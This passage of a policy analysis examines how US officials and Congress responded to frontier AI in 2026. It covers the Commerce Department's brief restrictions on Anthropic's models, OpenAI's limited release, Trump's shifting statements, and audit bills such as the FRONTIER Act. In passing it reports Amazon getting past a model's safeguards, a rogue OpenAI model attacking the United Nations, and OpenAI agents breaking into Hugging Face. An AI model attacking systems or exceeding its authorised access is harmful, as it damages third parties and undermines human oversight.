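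There is no public evidence that officials cited Anthropic's own warnings as a reason for restricting its models. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Lutnick did not explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

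The warnings probably contributed indirectly. In April, Anthropic told the government that a model with these abilities was too dangerous to release. In June, it released a model of the same class with safeguards meant to make it safe. When Amazon got past the safeguards, officials could conclude from Anthropic's own reasoning that the public now had the dangerous model. Anthropic then had to argue that the abilities Amazon had unlocked were unremarkable, which was awkward because it had spent two months describing them as exceptional.

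A policy expert gave Fox Business a second reason why warnings might have hurt Anthropic. The expert said the administration will take a tough stance if a company leads the discussion of AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem. Several sources also said officials had told Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of the June order.

The main rival explanation is the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products over a contract dispute with the Pentagon, not over its safety warnings. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell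 whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Because Anthropic both warned the most and was the company the administration was fighting, comparing it with OpenAI can't separate the effect of its warnings from the effect of that hostility.

On 26 June OpenAI too limited a release at the government's request, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which counts somewhat against pure hostility to Anthropic as the explanation. Altman called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The government had given Anthropic an order and made only a request of OpenAI, though OpenAI had just seen what might happen to a company that refused.

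The restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and noted that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also shut out people who defend computer networks in allied countries.

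A company that persuades officials its product is dangerous can't control what they do about it. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that he wanted this power to rely on outside tests and to protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government used such a power within the week, without publishing any test or standard. On 18 June members of Congress asked Lutnick for an explanation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

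### What Trump said in the autumn

Trump at first rejected Amodei's September essay, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

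These statements are more consistent than they might seem, because someone can think that extinction is a fantasy and still want light precautions against hackers. Trump did move from dismissing the danger to accepting that the government should manage some of it, but he never endorsed a slowdown or a binding law.

The September warnings are only one possible reason for the change. A rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations by 28 September, less than a week before Trump announced the task force, and criminals were using AI agents in more of their attacks. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and most voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Amodei also had a chance to make his case privately when he met Trump in late September, though the meeting left officials angry with Amodei.

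Trump's statements have been a poor guide to what his administration does. It took its most forceful action against an AI company in June, ten days after he signed an order promising not to require licences. In the autumn he sounded more open to guardrails, but *The Information* reported in early November that his administration was still refusing to release details of the voluntary framework, which it had reportedly finished in August.

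### Bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. A federal agency would license independent auditors to check whether frontier developers were dealing with catastrophic risks properly, and the developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In return, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but he opposed passing it as written because it might override far more state laws than it replaced.

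On 23 July the two of them and four colleagues from both parties introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Only two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure may have helped the bill attract attention, but it can't have prompted the bill, since the draft was already seven weeks old. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post on the bill, describes seven weeks as fast for Congress on any subject.

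Congress then slowed down. Three days after Amodei's September essay, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon. A day later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. The essay may have changed what some lawmakers said, but others, such as Senator Moreno, responded by asking Amodei to sound less alarmed.

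In the essay of 30 November, Amodei gave Congress five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, Constantin reports. Ortutay describes the demands for testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Amodei's proposals overlap with the draft by Obernolte and Trahan but go further.

| Subject | Amodei's November proposals | Obernolte and Trahan's June draft |
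|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Regular audits by companies that the government licenses |
| Access | Evaluators with the access of an employee | Auditors can demand relevant records |
| If safety falls short | The law blocks training or release above certain capability thresholds | Unclear what a company must do |
| State laws | States can go further in most areas | No state laws on AI development for three years |

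Audits therefore have a realistic chance of support from both parties, because some members of each already back them. A legal speed limit has much less of a chance, and Trump had rejected robust regulation only eleven days before Amodei proposed one. The proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry wrote in the conservative *National Review* on 1 December. One day is too little time to judge how legislators will respond. Every bill that has not passed expires when a new Congress takes office in January, so even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

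### Voters, campaign money and break-ins

In September, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect residents from the costs of data centers, while AI regulation was still pending. Voters see those costs on their electricity bills, and few of them rank extinction among their most important issues. A bill about electricity is also easier to write than one about superintelligence, so voters' concerns explain only part of the difference in speed. Still, the difference suggests that legislators act more readily on constituents' complaints than on executives' forecasts.

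Companies and investors also try to influence legislators with money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. A legislator who listened to Altman's warnings could therefore face an expensive campaign partly funded by OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

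Officials have acted fastest on security problems. Amazon's discovery led to a binding order within three days of Fable's release, whereas Trump took eight weeks after the Mythos announcement to sign an order that only told officials to design a voluntary framework. This comparison makes Amazon's warning look slightly more effective than it was, because Lutnick could use an existing law and did not need a vote. Amazon had also shown officials something they could watch happen, in another company's product. Still, the discovery might have attracted little interest in Washington if Anthropic had not spent the spring explaining what such a model could do.
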